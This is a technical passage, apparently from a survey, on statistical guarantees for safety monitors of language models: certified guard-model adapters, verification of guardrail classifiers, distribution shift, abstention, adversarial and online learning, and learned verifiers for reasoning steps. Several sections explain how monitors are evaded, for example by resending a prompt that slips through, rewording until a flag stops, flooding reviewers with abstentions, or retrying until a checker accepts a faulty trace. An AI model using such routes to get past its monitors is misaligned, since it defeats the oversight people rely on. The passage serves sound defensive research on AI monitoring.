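It also predicts that fewer examples will be enough if a model already represents the bad behaviour clearly in its activations, since training then only has to find that representation. Two sets of experiments fit this. Wu and Wei's all-layer probe needed far fewer labels on the largest model than on the smallest. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* tested probes for spam and dishonesty with one to ten positive examples, and larger models again needed fewer. In those tests, adding many negative examples worked better on average than using equal numbers of positives and negatives. Wider margins in larger models would explain why they needed fewer examples in both sets of experiments, though this is a conjecture.

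Training the monitored model itself shrinks the supply of training examples, because the model produces fewer bad actions as it improves. Suppose its rate of bad actions is 1/√N after training on N of them. Over a million actions, it then produces only about 13,000 bad ones, and the rate ends near 0.9%. Training on a million bad actions would have brought the rate down to 0.1%. A monitor that only blocks actions leaves the model unchanged, so the supply of examples doesn't shrink.

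### Guarantees from short descriptions

The finite-class bound divides the failure probability δ equally among all the monitors in H. The shares don't have to be equal, provided the developers fix them before seeing the data. Suppose each monitor h has a code of |h| bits, and no code is the beginning of another. By Kraft's inequality, the numbers 2^(−|h|) then add up to at most 1, so we can give each monitor a share of δ × 2^(−|h|). Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound imply that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every monitor satisfies

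true error ≤ training error + √((|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

A monitor with a short description gets a tight bound, even if others in the class would take billions of bits to describe. This is the simplest compression-based PAC-Bayes bound. In general, a PAC-Bayes bound starts from a prior, which is a set of weights on the monitors that doesn't depend on the training sample. The penalty grows as training moves away from that prior.

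*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Safety Monitoring*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses such bounds to certify language-model monitors with strongly compressed adapters. Lamb and colleagues give detailed results for their method, LoRA-GT, which adapts guard models (language models already trained to recognize unsafe text) to the rules of a particular dataset. Only the adapter counts towards the description, because the guard model is fixed in advance.

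Standard low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds two small trainable matrices to each weight matrix. The smallest LoRA-GT adapter instead trains one number per layer, which controls a fixed random change to that layer's weights. After training, LoRA-GT rounds each number to −1, 0 or 1 times a scale shared by all layers and stores it in 2 bits. For a guard model with 32 layers and 8 billion weights, the numbers take 64 bits and the scale takes 16, for a total of 80. A separate scale for each layer would raise the total to 576 bits.

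The bound that Lamb and colleagues use is tighter than the one above when errors are rare. In an equivalent form, it measures the distance between two error rates q and p by kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), and it guarantees that

kl(training error, true error) ≤ (L ln 2 + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ))/n,

where L is |h| plus a few bits that record the length of the code. For an 80-bit adapter, L = 91. With 792 examples and δ = 5%, the right-hand side is 0.088. If the training error is 15%, the largest true error that satisfies the inequality is 33.5%. With 300,567 examples and the same training error, it is 15.8%.

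Lamb and colleagues tested five guard models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights, on four datasets. The table gives the range across the five models, with δ = 5%. The certified errors are for LoRA-GT.

| Dataset | Training examples | Test error, LoRA-GT | Certified error | Test error, standard LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida (replies to attempted jailbreaks) | 792 | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% | 8.7–11.2% |
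| OpenAI Moderation (user prompts) | 1,344 | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% | 8.0–11.6% |
| Aegis 2.0 (prompts and replies) | 28,984 | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% | 10.6–11.8% |
| BeaverTails (replies to questions) | 300,567 | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% | 14.0–14.6% |

On BeaverTails the certified error is within two percentage points of the test error for every model. The bound hardly depends on the size of the guard model. It is 17.4% for a model with 0.6 billion weights, and the best bound for a model with 8 billion is 16.9%. Standard LoRA had a vacuous bound in every case. Its adapters for BeaverTails took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits, or roughly 3 to 90 bits per training example.

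The bound works here, but not in Nagarajan and Kolter's example, because an 80-bit adapter is too small to store the noise in its training set. In their example, the trained weights consist largely of noise from the training set, so encoding them would take many bits. The same reasoning applies to prompted monitors, where only a prompt chosen to fit the data adds to the description length.

Rounding to two bits per number also raises the training error. On the two small datasets, the benefit of a shorter description outweighed the added error, but on the two large ones the bounds were better on average with four bits, because the length of the description mattered less.

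The guarantee is much weaker than one a simple test could give for a better monitor. Egida has 196 test examples. If a standard LoRA adapter gets 10% of them wrong, its true error is at most about 18% with 95% confidence, even after a union bound over the six LoRA configurations that Lamb and colleagues tried. The best LoRA-GT certificate on Egida is 36%. Lamb and colleagues also compared PAC-Bayes with testing on held-back training data. The test gave tighter bounds once they held back about 10% of the data on the two small datasets, or about 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails the two methods' bounds stayed within three percentage points of each other.

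PAC-Bayes gives a guarantee that uses every example for both training and certification, which matters most when labels are very scarce. Unlike a test, it also explains why a small adapter on a large model can generalize from a few hundred examples. The guarantee holds only if the guard model didn't see the certification examples during its own training, and Lamb and colleagues write that they know of no such overlap. Like the earlier bounds, the guarantee covers the average error on one fixed distribution, so it doesn't limit the miss rate when harmful inputs are rare.

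### Verifying one trained monitor

Developers can also leave the class out of the analysis and examine the classifier they have. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues come close to this in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. Their monitor raises an alarm when a score from an external model passes a threshold. They set the threshold by risk control, which uses labelled data to keep a chosen error rate below a limit. The external model can be any size, because only the threshold depends on those labels. This simple monitor was competitive with more elaborate ones on mathematical reasoning and attempted attacks.

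Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, go further and use no sampling guarantees. They trained three guardrail classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and checked whether each one flags every point in a region of its activations. The region was a box around the activations of 10,000 toxic texts, rotated to align with the directions in which those activations vary most. Each classifier ends in a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, and an increasing function then converts this sum to a score between 0 and 1.

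To find the lowest score in a box, we take the lower end of the box on each axis with a positive weight and the upper end on each axis with a negative weight. If the score at that corner is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. This guarantee has no probability of failure and requires no assumption about how inputs arise. The calculation takes only one step per axis because it covers the final weighted sum and not the network that produces the activations.

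All three classifiers failed, both with a single box and with several smaller boxes around clusters of texts. This is limited evidence of hidden flaws, because the worst corner combines the least favourable value on every axis, and there may be no text that produces it. Kezins and colleagues can't convert such a point back into a prompt. They did find that some of the toxic texts used to build the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. But a single box around all the texts must contain those too, so it was bound to fail, and scoring the texts directly would have revealed the same misses. The boxes also generalized poorly for the largest model, where a single box contained only 23% of the held-out toxic texts.

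Kezins and colleagues also replaced the boxes with Gaussian distributions fitted to the toxic activations, and calculated how much of each distribution lies above the threshold. At the threshold that best balanced misses and false alarms, the share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These figures describe the fitted distributions, and the share of actual toxic texts caught can differ. In a separate test on 100 toxic texts, BERT caught 86 and Llama caught all 100.

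Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its certified share from 55% to 100%, but it also raised the number of false alarms on 100 harmless texts from 6 to 59. Even with a certified share of 100%, BERT missed some of the known toxic texts because it scored them below 0.13.

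## What is left of the guarantee when inputs change or an opponent chooses them?

The sampling guarantees so far, whether they use d, a short description or a held-back test, all assume that a monitor's future inputs come from the same distribution as its examples. An opponent who chooses the inputs can violate that assumption. Suppose a monitor misclassifies only 0.1% of ordinary inputs. If an opponent finds one harmful input that the monitor passes, they can send it repeatedly, and the monitor will be wrong every time.

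The assumption can also fail in milder ways, as when inputs drift to a new distribution or an opponent makes small changes to ordinary inputs. A finite VC dimension is then still enough for learning, under some further conditions. It is no longer enough when an opponent chooses each input after seeing the monitor's earlier outputs.

### A new distribution

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bound a monitor's error on inputs from a new distribution. They call the distribution of the labelled examples the source and the distribution of the later inputs the target. Given m unlabelled inputs from each, with probability at least 1 − δ every monitor in H satisfies

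target error ≤ source error + G + 4 × √((2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m) + λ.

The earlier bounds or a held-back test can limit the source error. G measures how far the two samples differ, as far as H can tell. For any two monitors in H, we can measure how often they disagree on the source sample and how often on the target sample. G is the largest gap between these two rates over all pairs of monitors. (The paper writes it as half of a quantity called the HΔH-divergence.)

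Two cut-off monitors disagree on the inputs that score between their cut-offs, so for this class G is the largest change in the share of inputs in any one band of scores. Suppose the right cut-off is 5.2, training picks 5, and 2% of last year's commands scored between the two, so the source error is 2%. If 40% of this year's commands score in that band, the target error is 40% and G is at least 38 percentage points. If no other band has changed more, the bound equals the target error, apart from its sampling term.

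The third term accounts for the error in estimating G from samples. It depends on the VC dimension because the estimate has to hold for all pairs of monitors at once. For d = 10 and δ = 5%, this term is 20 percentage points with 100,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution. Reducing it to one point takes about 60 million from each.

The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target errors that any single monitor in H achieves. If a new policy forbids commands that last year's policy allowed, λ can be large even though the commands haven't changed. No monitor in H then does well under both policies, and training on last year's labels can't be expected to produce one that does well under the new policy. Unlabelled inputs give no information about λ, so developers have to assume it is small or collect labels from the target.

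To prove the bound, let h* be the monitor whose source and target errors sum to λ. On the target, a trained monitor h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most the true value of G. On the source, they disagree only where one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus G plus λ.

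Developers can estimate G by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The classifier must have the form "flag if these two monitors disagree". If H contains the reverse of each of its monitors, and the best such classifier errs on 40% of a balanced sample, the estimate is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 20%. Finding the best classifier is computationally intractable for most choices of H. A worse classifier gives too low a value for G, so the resulting bound may be too optimistic.

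A larger class lowers λ, because it is more likely to contain a monitor that does well on both distributions, but it also raises G. If disagreements between monitors in H can separate every source input in the samples from every target input, G is 100% and the bound is vacuous. Fully fine-tuned language models are probably flexible enough to separate them this way.

A few labelled examples from the target can help. Ben-David and colleagues analyse training that minimizes a weighted average of the source and target errors, with weight α on the target. This average differs from the target error by at most (1 − α) times the sum of λ and the true G. Raising α shrinks this gap but makes the result depend more on the few target examples, which give only a noisy estimate of the target error.

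### Permission to abstain

The bound above is uninformative if the new inputs have nothing in common with the old ones. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a guarantee that holds for any new distribution if the monitor may abstain. The guarantee assumes that the correct rule belongs to H and stays the same, and that the learner can look at a batch of unlabelled new inputs before deciding where to abstain.

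A band monitor shows why the learner needs to see the new inputs before deciding where to abstain. Suppose a command is dangerous if its score lies in some unknown band, and all the training examples are harmless. The band could lie in any gap between neighbouring training scores. A learner that decides in advance must either abstain in every gap, and so on nearly all future inputs, or risk an opponent sending many inputs from the gap that holds the band. A learner that sees the new inputs first can limit its abstentions to gaps that contain more than k of them and pass everything else. The band lies within a single gap, so this learner makes at most k mistakes.

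For other classes, Goldwasser and colleagues use an algorithm called Rejectron. It first trains a monitor h on the labelled examples. Then it searches H for another monitor that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the new inputs. If it finds one, it abstains wherever the two disagree and repeats the search on the remaining inputs until it finds no more such monitors.

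At that point h is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the new inputs, because otherwise the correct rule would be a rival. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the new inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. Rejectron never abstains on a training example, and the region where it abstains depends on at most 1/ε rivals. By a VC argument, it therefore abstains on at most about d/(εn) of future inputs from the old distribution, ignoring logarithmic factors. A smaller ε means fewer mistakes but more abstentions, and the two bounds are equal when ε is about √(d/n).

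The full theorem takes n labelled examples from the old distribution and n unlabelled inputs from the new one. With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron abstains on at most a fraction ε* of old-style inputs and gives a wrong verdict on at most 2ε* of new ones, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

For d = 10 and δ = 5%, reaching ε* = 1% takes about 13.7 million labelled examples and as many unlabelled inputs. Learning to 1% error on an unchanged distribution took 29,000 labelled examples. Some of the difference comes from the constants, and the rest comes from the error bound shrinking as √(d/n) instead of d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can improve on the √(d/n) rate.

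A second version of the theorem covers an opponent who knows h, the training data and the algorithm. The opponent can replace any number of the n ordinary inputs in a batch with their own before Rejectron decides where to abstain. Whatever the opponent does, the limits on mistakes in the altered batch and on abstentions in the original batch are again of order √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors.

Neither version limits how often the monitor abstains on the new inputs. No theorem could set a fixed limit, since abstaining on all of them may be the only safe course. If human reviewers handle the abstentions, an opponent who can't get a harmful input past the monitor may still be able to overwhelm the reviewers. The method also works in batches, so it suits daily review better than blocking commands before they run. The guarantee is also weaker when H contains no perfect monitor. If the best one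 has an error of η on both distributions, the combined rate of mistakes and abstentions can't be guaranteed to fall below the order of √η, which is 10% for η = 1%.

### Small alterations of each input

An opponent may also start from an ordinary input and change it slightly, for example by rewording a request or adjusting the pixels of an image. We model this by giving each input x a set U(x) of allowed alterations, which the learner knows. A monitor's robust error is the probability that a random input has at least one allowed alteration that the monitor misclassifies. The training examples are still random and unaltered.

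The obvious method, picking a monitor from H that is right on every allowed alteration of every training example, can fail even when d = 1. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) showed that this is true of every proper learner, meaning one that always returns a member of H.

A version of their example has 300 commands, each with many allowed rewordings, and no two commands share a rewording. For every choice of 100 commands, H contains one rule that passes a single rewording of each of those 100 and flags everything else. Each rule uses different rewordings, so no two rules pass the same input. Shattering two inputs would require one rule that passes both and another that passes only the first. Those two rules would both pass the first input, so no pair can be shattered and d is 1.

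Now suppose that only 200 of the commands occur in practice, all equally likely and all dangerous. One rule in H has all 100 of its weak points on commands that never occur, so its robust error is zero. A sample of 100 examples covers at most 100 of the 200 commands. The learner can choose a rule with no weak points among those, but the sample doesn't show which of the remaining commands occur. On average, at least half of the chosen rule's weak points fall on commands that do occur, so its average robust error is at least 50/200, or 25%. More examples would solve this case, but Montasser and colleagues combine such classes for every sample size into a single class that still has d = 1. No number of examples is enough for a proper learner on that class.

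A learner can avoid this difficulty if it may return a classifier outside H. No two rules in the class of 300 commands share a weak rewording, so a majority vote of any three different rules flags every rewording of every command. Montasser and colleagues proved that every class with finite VC dimension is robustly learnable by voting, whatever alterations are allowed.

Their 2019 bound on the number of examples was proportional to d × d*, up to logarithmic factors. Here d* is the dual VC dimension, which swaps the roles of monitors and inputs. It is the largest number of monitors in H for which every pattern of verdicts occurs on some input. For half-spaces, d* is about the same as d, but for some classes it is as high as 2^(d+1) − 1, which is 2,047 for d = 10.

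Two papers independently removed the factor d* when some member of H has zero robust error. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) used bagging, and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) used a different method. Both reached the rate (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, and the second paper also found the best rate for the agnostic case, (d + ln(1/δ))/ε². These are the rates of ordinary learning, so in the worst case over classes of a given d, robustness increases the number of examples needed by at most a constant factor.

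Hanneke and Shaeiri train a separate monitor on each subset of the m training examples and take a majority vote. Each monitor must be right on all allowed alterations of the examples in its subset. The proof counts the failures, which are examples that an opponent could alter to fool the vote if the learner had never seen them. Let q be the number of failures, and fix one successful alteration for each.

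For each failure, at least half of the monitors trained without that example are wrong on its alteration. Half of all subsets leave the example out, so at least a quarter of all monitors are wrong there. At least 1/16 of the monitors are therefore wrong on q/5 or more of the q altered inputs. By the Sauer-Shelah lemma, the monitors produce at most (eq/d)ᵈ patterns of mistakes on these inputs when q is at least d, so some pattern with q/5 or more mistakes comes from at least one in 16(eq/d)ᵈ subsets. A monitor is never wrong on an alteration of an example it was trained on, so every subset that leads to this pattern must leave out the same q/5 or more examples. At most one subset in 2^(q/5) does. Because 2^(q/5) grows exponentially with q and the number of patterns grows only polynomially, both bounds can hold only if q is at most 60d.

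With d = 10, there are at most 600 failures no matter how large m is. The average robust error of the vote is therefore at most about 600/m, which is 1% with 60,000 examples. This bound holds only on average over training sets. A bound that holds with high probability requires a further vote over monitors trained on different amounts of the data.

Robust learning takes more computation than ordinary learning. Nobody can train on all 2ᵐ subsets, but a random selection is enough, and its size is proportional to d* plus logarithmic terms. Montasser shows that a learner cannot avoid this dependence on d* if it can use the class only by calling a robust training procedure. For some classes with d = 10, any learner that makes fewer than 2,047 calls has at least a one-in-three chance of a robust error above 20%, no matter how many examples it has. By contrast, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's majority vote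 for ordinary learning needs only three training runs.

Each call is also hard to carry out. Developers approximate it with adversarial training, which searches for harmful alterations and trains on them, but the search can miss some. Hanneke and Shaeiri note that continued adversarial training can lower the robust error on the training set while raising it on new inputs. They suggest that voting might reduce this problem but haven't tested it.

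The guarantee covers only the alterations in U(x). Goldwasser and colleagues cite a study that found opponents evading detectors of explicit images with conspicuous changes, such as a large coloured rectangle laid over the picture. If U(x) contains only barely visible changes, the guarantee does not cover these.

### Inputs chosen in response to verdicts

In online learning, inputs arrive one at a time, and the monitor gives a verdict on each before learning the correct label. In the hardest version, an opponent who has seen all the earlier verdicts chooses each input and its label, as long as some member of H fits every label so far. A reasoner that keeps searching for steps its checker will approve is a similar opponent. This setting assumes no distribution over inputs, so we count mistakes instead of measuring an error rate.

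Nick Littlestone showed in the 1980s how many mistakes an opponent can force. His measure uses a mistake tree, in which every path from top to bottom has the same length. Each branching point holds an input and has two branches, one for "flag" and one for "pass". The class H shatters the tree if, for every path, some monitor in H gives all the labels along that path. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree that H shatters.

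For cut-off monitors on the scores 1, 2 and 3, the tree starts with 2. If the label is "flag", the next input is 1, and if it is "pass", the next is 3. The tree has four paths, and each matches one of the four possible cut-offs. The Littlestone dimension is therefore 2, although d = 1.

An opponent can force one mistake per level by walking down the tree and declaring every verdict wrong. The learner can also limit its mistakes to that number. For each input, the learner divides the version space into the monitors that flag the input and those that pass it, and gives the verdict of the part with the larger Littlestone dimension. Each mistake then lowers the dimension of the version space by at least one, because the two parts can't both have the same dimension L as the whole. If they did, joining their trees under the new input would give a tree of depth L + 1, which is more than a dimension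 of L allows.

A shattered set of d inputs gives a tree of depth d, with the same input at every point on a level, so the Littlestone dimension is at least the VC dimension, and it can be much larger. For example, a million ordered scores allow 1,000,001 cut-off monitors. If the opponent always picks the middle score of the undecided range, each step roughly halves the number of surviving cut-offs, and at least one is left after 19 steps. The opponent can force 19 mistakes but not 20, because a tree of depth 20 needs 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 monitors. If the scores can be any real numbers, there is always another score between the highest one labelled "pass" and the lowest one labelled "flag", so the opponent can force mistakes without limit.

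Cut-offs have VC dimension 1 in both cases, so the dimension doesn't reflect the difference between them. The earlier class, whose rules flag either nothing or a single input, also has VC dimension 1, but there an opponent can force only one mistake. The learner passes every input until it is wrong, and the first input it should have flagged identifies the rule.

On a computer, every class is finite, so the number of mistakes can be bounded. A learner that always follows the majority of the version space eliminates at least half of it with each mistake, so it makes at most log₂|H| mistakes. This bound is 1,660 for prompts of up to 100 tokens and 65,552 for a linear probe on 4,096 activations with 16-bit weights. The bound for the probe is mainly theoretical, because no computer could take a majority vote over 2^65,552 probes.

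A margin gives a more practical limit. The perceptron's limit of (R/γ)² mistakes does not depend on inputs being random, so it also holds against an opponent, provided that every input they send respects the margin. The binary search against cut-offs works because its inputs get closer and closer to the cut-off, eventually violating any fixed margin.

All these limits hold only if the learner receives the correct label after every verdict. A monitor that passes a harmful command may never receive that label. Abstention can also help with streams. Montasser lists several papers, from 2023 and 2026, that extend the approach of Goldwasser and colleagues to streams where an opponent injects inputs.

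### Opponents with imperfect aim

The binary search works only if the opponent can hit an ever narrower range of scores. *Online Learning* (2011) proposed studying opponents whose choices are slightly random, in the hope of making classes with infinite Littlestone dimension learnable. In the version that later work adopted, the opponent picks a distribution in each round, and the input is drawn at random from it. The distribution must be σ-smooth, meaning that it gives no set of inputs more than 1/σ times its probability under a fixed reference distribution, such as the uniform one. At σ = 1 the opponent must use the reference distribution itself, and as σ approaches 0 they can aim more precisely.

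Suppose σ = 0.01 and the reference distribution is uniform over the range of scores. After ten halvings, the undecided band covers 1/1,024 of the range. The opponent can choose a score in the band with probability at most 100/1,024, or about 10%, and each further halving of the band halves this bound.

Regret, the usual measure of success, is the learner's number of mistakes minus that of the best single monitor in H on the same inputs. *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (2020) gives a regret of order √(dT ln(T/σ)) over T rounds if the opponent fixes all the distributions in advance. It also explains why the ghost-sample argument fails against opponents who adapt. That argument swaps training and ghost inputs by coin toss, but if the opponent reacts to earlier inputs, each swap affects all the inputs that follow. After t rounds there are 2ᵗ possible next inputs,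 and counting labellings over so many inputs gives no useful bound.

*Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021), by Nika Haghtalab, Tim Roughgarden and Abhishek Shetty, solves this with a coupling argument. For each round we imagine a pool of independent draws from the reference distribution, somewhat more than 1/σ of them. We can almost always take the opponent's input from this pool without changing its distribution. Every input in the game then belongs to one large set of independent draws, which the opponent can't influence, and the Sauer-Shelah lemma limits the number of labellings of that set. The resulting regret is of order

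√(Td ln(T/(dσ))) + d ln(T/(dσ)),

up to further logarithmic factors, and a nearly matching lower bound shows that the first term can't be much smaller.

For a million rounds, d = 10 and σ = 0.01, the formula gives about 12,900 more mistakes than the best monitor makes, or 1.3% of the rounds, if we set the unknown factors to 1. If the opponent can aim 10,000 times more precisely, which makes σ 10,000 times smaller, this rises only to about 1.6%, because σ appears inside a logarithm. The VC dimension is therefore a good guide again, even when the opponent sees every verdict and can choose the labels. The smoothness assumption is hard to justify, however. For example, someone who pastes the same successful prompt into every message is not σ-smooth for any reasonable σ.

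### Inputs from a process that a computer can simulate

*Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) drops the limit on how precisely inputs can be aimed. Inputs may depend on one another in any way, for example as successive states of the weather do. The paper instead assumes that the learner has a simulator, a program that generates sequences from the same process or a similar one. It also requires that the correct rule belongs to H and that nothing in the game changes that rule.

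The learner generates simulated inputs, which have no labels. By the Sauer-Shelah lemma, H can label N of them in at most roughly Nᵈ ways. For each labelling, the learner trains one candidate, which is a majority vote of three monitors. One of the candidates is likely to be close to the correct rule on the real inputs, since those come from the same process as the simulated ones. As the real labels arrive, the learner gives more weight to the candidates with fewer mistakes. The regret from searching among the candidates grows with the logarithm of their number, so with an exact simulator and N = T, the total regret is of order d log T. The best rate for independent inputs is about the same.

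If no simulator is available, the learner can build a universal one, as long as some program generates the real inputs in a known, polynomial amount of time. The universal simulator in effect runs a randomly chosen program, so every short program has a reasonable chance of being the one it runs. If the shortest program for the real process has K bits, the regret is at most of the order of

d log T + d × K² × 2ᴷ.

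The second term doesn't grow with T, so the average regret per round approaches zero as T grows. Voitovych and colleagues connect this with the widely held belief that efficient computers can simulate natural processes. If that belief is true, every class of finite VC dimension is learnable in nature without any assumption of independence. But for d = 10 and a program of only 100 bits, the second term is about 10³⁵, so the bound is vacuous for any sequence that a monitor will ever process. Another version replaces this term with one proportional to d × K, but its running time is exponential in T.

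The result also fails if no member of H is perfect. Voitovych and colleagues show that any learner that uses a finite number of simulated sequences can then have regret proportional to T, even for cut-off monitors and an exact simulator. A stronger simulator, which can continue a sequence from any point, brings the regret back to the order of √(dT). Continuing a sequence this way is computationally hard for the universal simulator, though, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

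For monitors, the most restrictive condition is that nature draws the whole sequence of inputs before the monitor gives its first verdict. An opponent who tries a new wording each time the monitor flags the last one violates this condition, however little computing power they have.

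## Can a checker be learned that never approves a bad step?

A language model can write out a solution step by step, have a second model check the steps, and revise the solution until the checker approves it. The language model is then also choosing inputs in response to the checker's verdicts.

In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) set out what such a checker could be trained to guarantee. A verifier reads a problem and the first few steps of a reasoning trace, which has at most T steps, and accepts if the last step it read follows from what came before. If an earlier step was wrong, the verdict doesn't matter. To check a whole trace, the verifier runs on the first step, then on the first two, and so on. It accepts the trace if it accepts all these prefixes. Otherwise, its first rejection marks the faulty step.

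H is now a class of verifiers with VC dimension d. One member of H, the true verifier, classifies every step correctly. It checks only whether each step is valid, so a trace of valid steps can pass without solving the problem.

A checker makes a soundness error when it approves a faulty step and a completeness error when it rejects a correct one. Balcan and colleagues study three goals, which treat these errors differently. The table gives the number of examples their bounds require for a class of 1,000 verifiers at ε = 1% and δ = 5%, with η = 10% for the last goal.

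| Goal | Training data | Learning rule | Guarantee | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Random traces, with the first faulty step marked | Pick any verifier that fits | Right on all but ε of traces from the same source | 991 traces |
| Trustable, few solutions | Random problems, each with all its correct solutions | Pick any verifier that fits the solutions and every one-step departure from them | Right on every possible trace, for all but ε of problems | 991 problems |
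| Trustable, many solutions | Random problems, each with one random correct solution | Accept only what every consistent verifier accepts | Never accepts a faulty trace, and accepts at least 1 − η of the correct ones for all but ε of problems | 696,000 solutions |

### Simple verification

A verifier gets a trace right only if it accepts every step before the first fault and rejects the faulty step. For a finite class, the earlier bound applies with traces as the examples, so (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε traces are enough.

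For an infinite class we need the growth function. A sample of n traces contains up to nT prefixes, and a verifier's verdicts on those prefixes determine which traces it gets right. H can therefore produce at most Π(nT) patterns of right and wrong traces, which is at most (enT/d)ᵈ by the Sauer-Shelah lemma. It can produce all 2ⁿ patterns only if n is at most d × log₂(enT/d), which is of order d log T. Judging whole traces thus raises the effective VC dimension from d to about d log T, and Balcan and colleagues give a sample size of order

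(d log T + log(1/δ))/ε.

The ghost-sample inequality, with Π(2nT) in place of Π(2n), adds a term of order d ln(1/ε) inside the bracket, which the paper's statement omits. In the running case (d = 10, ε = 1%, δ = 5%), the inequality requires 29,000 examples for single steps, 43,400 for traces of 100 steps and 57,500 for traces of 10,000 steps. The number of examples grows slowly with trace length T because T appears only inside a logarithm.

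The dimension d can be small even when there are infinitely many problems, steps and verifiers. In an example adapted from the paper, the problem states a budget and each step spends some of it. A verifier accepts a step if the remaining balance lies within a learned band. This is the band monitor again, so d = 2.

### Why retrying defeats it

Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, and a verifier accepts every correct trace and 1% of the faulty ones. The verifier's error on the model's traces is just under 1%, so it meets the simple goal. But in every 1,000 attempts, it accepts about ten faulty traces and one correct one. If the model keeps submitting attempts until the verifier accepts one, the accepted trace is therefore faulty about 91% of the time.

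In this example, every attempt comes from the original distribution. In practice, a model that is told which step failed will probably keep the earlier steps and replace that one. The verifier's feedback then changes the distribution, so the simple guarantee doesn't cover the new trace, which may be unlike anything in the training sample.

### Trustable verification

Trustable verification still assumes that problems come from a fixed distribution, but it assumes nothing about traces. For most problems, the verifier must be right about every possible trace.

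The training data come from a gold-standard reasoner, a trusted source that supplies every correct solution to each sampled problem, with at most k solutions per problem. The set of possible steps, Σ, must be finite. A legitimate solution that the reasoner would not produce counts as faulty.

The correct solutions to a problem form a tree that starts at the problem statement and branches wherever two solutions diverge. At each point in the tree, the learner labels as faulty every step in Σ that doesn't continue a correct solution. Any faulty trace leaves the tree at some step, and that step is one of these labelled examples. A verifier that is right on the tree and on all these examples therefore rejects every faulty trace for that problem, however the reasoner produced it.

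Each problem now counts as one example, which the verifier gets right only if it makes no mistakes on that problem. The finite-class bound is the same as before, so 991 problems are enough for 1,000 verifiers. Each problem involves at most kT|Σ| prefixes, so for a class of VC dimension d the bound is of order (d log(kT|Σ|) + log(1/δ))/ε.

With three solutions per problem, 100 steps per solution and 10,000 possible steps, the ghost-sample inequality requires about 74,700 problems in the running case. If a step can instead be any text of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible steps, and the number of problems rises only to about 719,000. That is still manageable, but no computer could list all the departures. A learner would have to search for departures that its verifier wrongly accepts, and the guarantee would fail if the search missed any.

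A verifier this strict can also be used to find solutions. If each problem has a single gold-standard solution, we can try every possible first step until the verifier accepts one, then every second step, and so on. With 10,000 possible steps and 100 steps per solution, this takes at most a million calls. Learning to verify is then about as hard as learning to solve. This no longer holds when the set of possible steps, Σ, is very large, or when the verifier only has to reject a faulty trace by the time it is complete. For example, checking a proposed solution to a logical formula is easy, but finding one is believed to be intractable, even when exactly one exists.

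The guarantee still does not cover a fraction ε of problems. On those, a reasoner that keeps trying may get a faulty trace accepted, and an opponent who can choose the problem may look for such a problem.

### Accepting only what every consistent verifier accepts

Many problems have too many correct solutions to list. For the third goal, the learner sees one random correct solution to each sampled problem and no faulty ones. It accepts a trace only if every verifier in the version space accepts it.

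The true verifier agrees with all the examples, so it is always in the version space. If every consistent verifier accepts a trace, the true verifier therefore accepts it too. This holds with certainty for any number of examples. With no examples, the rule accepts only what all 1,000 verifiers accept, which may be nothing. More examples eliminate verifiers that are too strict, so the rule rejects fewer correct traces.

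This can take far more examples than picking one good verifier, because the rule rejects a correct trace if any surviving verifier rejects it. Consider a set of verifiers that, between them, reject more than a fraction r of correct traces. All of them survive n examples with probability at most (1 − r)ⁿ. The class has 2^|H| subsets, so by the union bound the chance that the survivors form such a set is at most 2^|H| × e^(−rn). If the rule rejects more than a fraction η of the correct traces on more than a fraction ε of problems, it rejects more than ηε of them overall. Setting r = ηε gives

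n ≥ (|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(ηε).

For 1,000 verifiers, this bound gives about 696,000 examples. It contains |H| ln 2, which is 693, where the earlier bounds contain ln|H|, which is 6.9. Doubling the number of verifiers adds about 693,000 examples to this bound and 69 to the simple bound.

Balcan and colleagues show that for some classes the number of examples needed grows in proportion to |H|. Suppose all possible traces for a single problem are divided into 1,000 equal groups, and verifier i rejects group i and accepts everything else. One group, chosen at random, is faulty. Each correct example rules out at most one group as the faulty one, so after 250 examples at least 750 candidates remain. A learner that accepts at least half of the correct traces must accept traces from at least 250 of those remaining groups, so it has at least a one-in-three chance of accepting a faulty trace.

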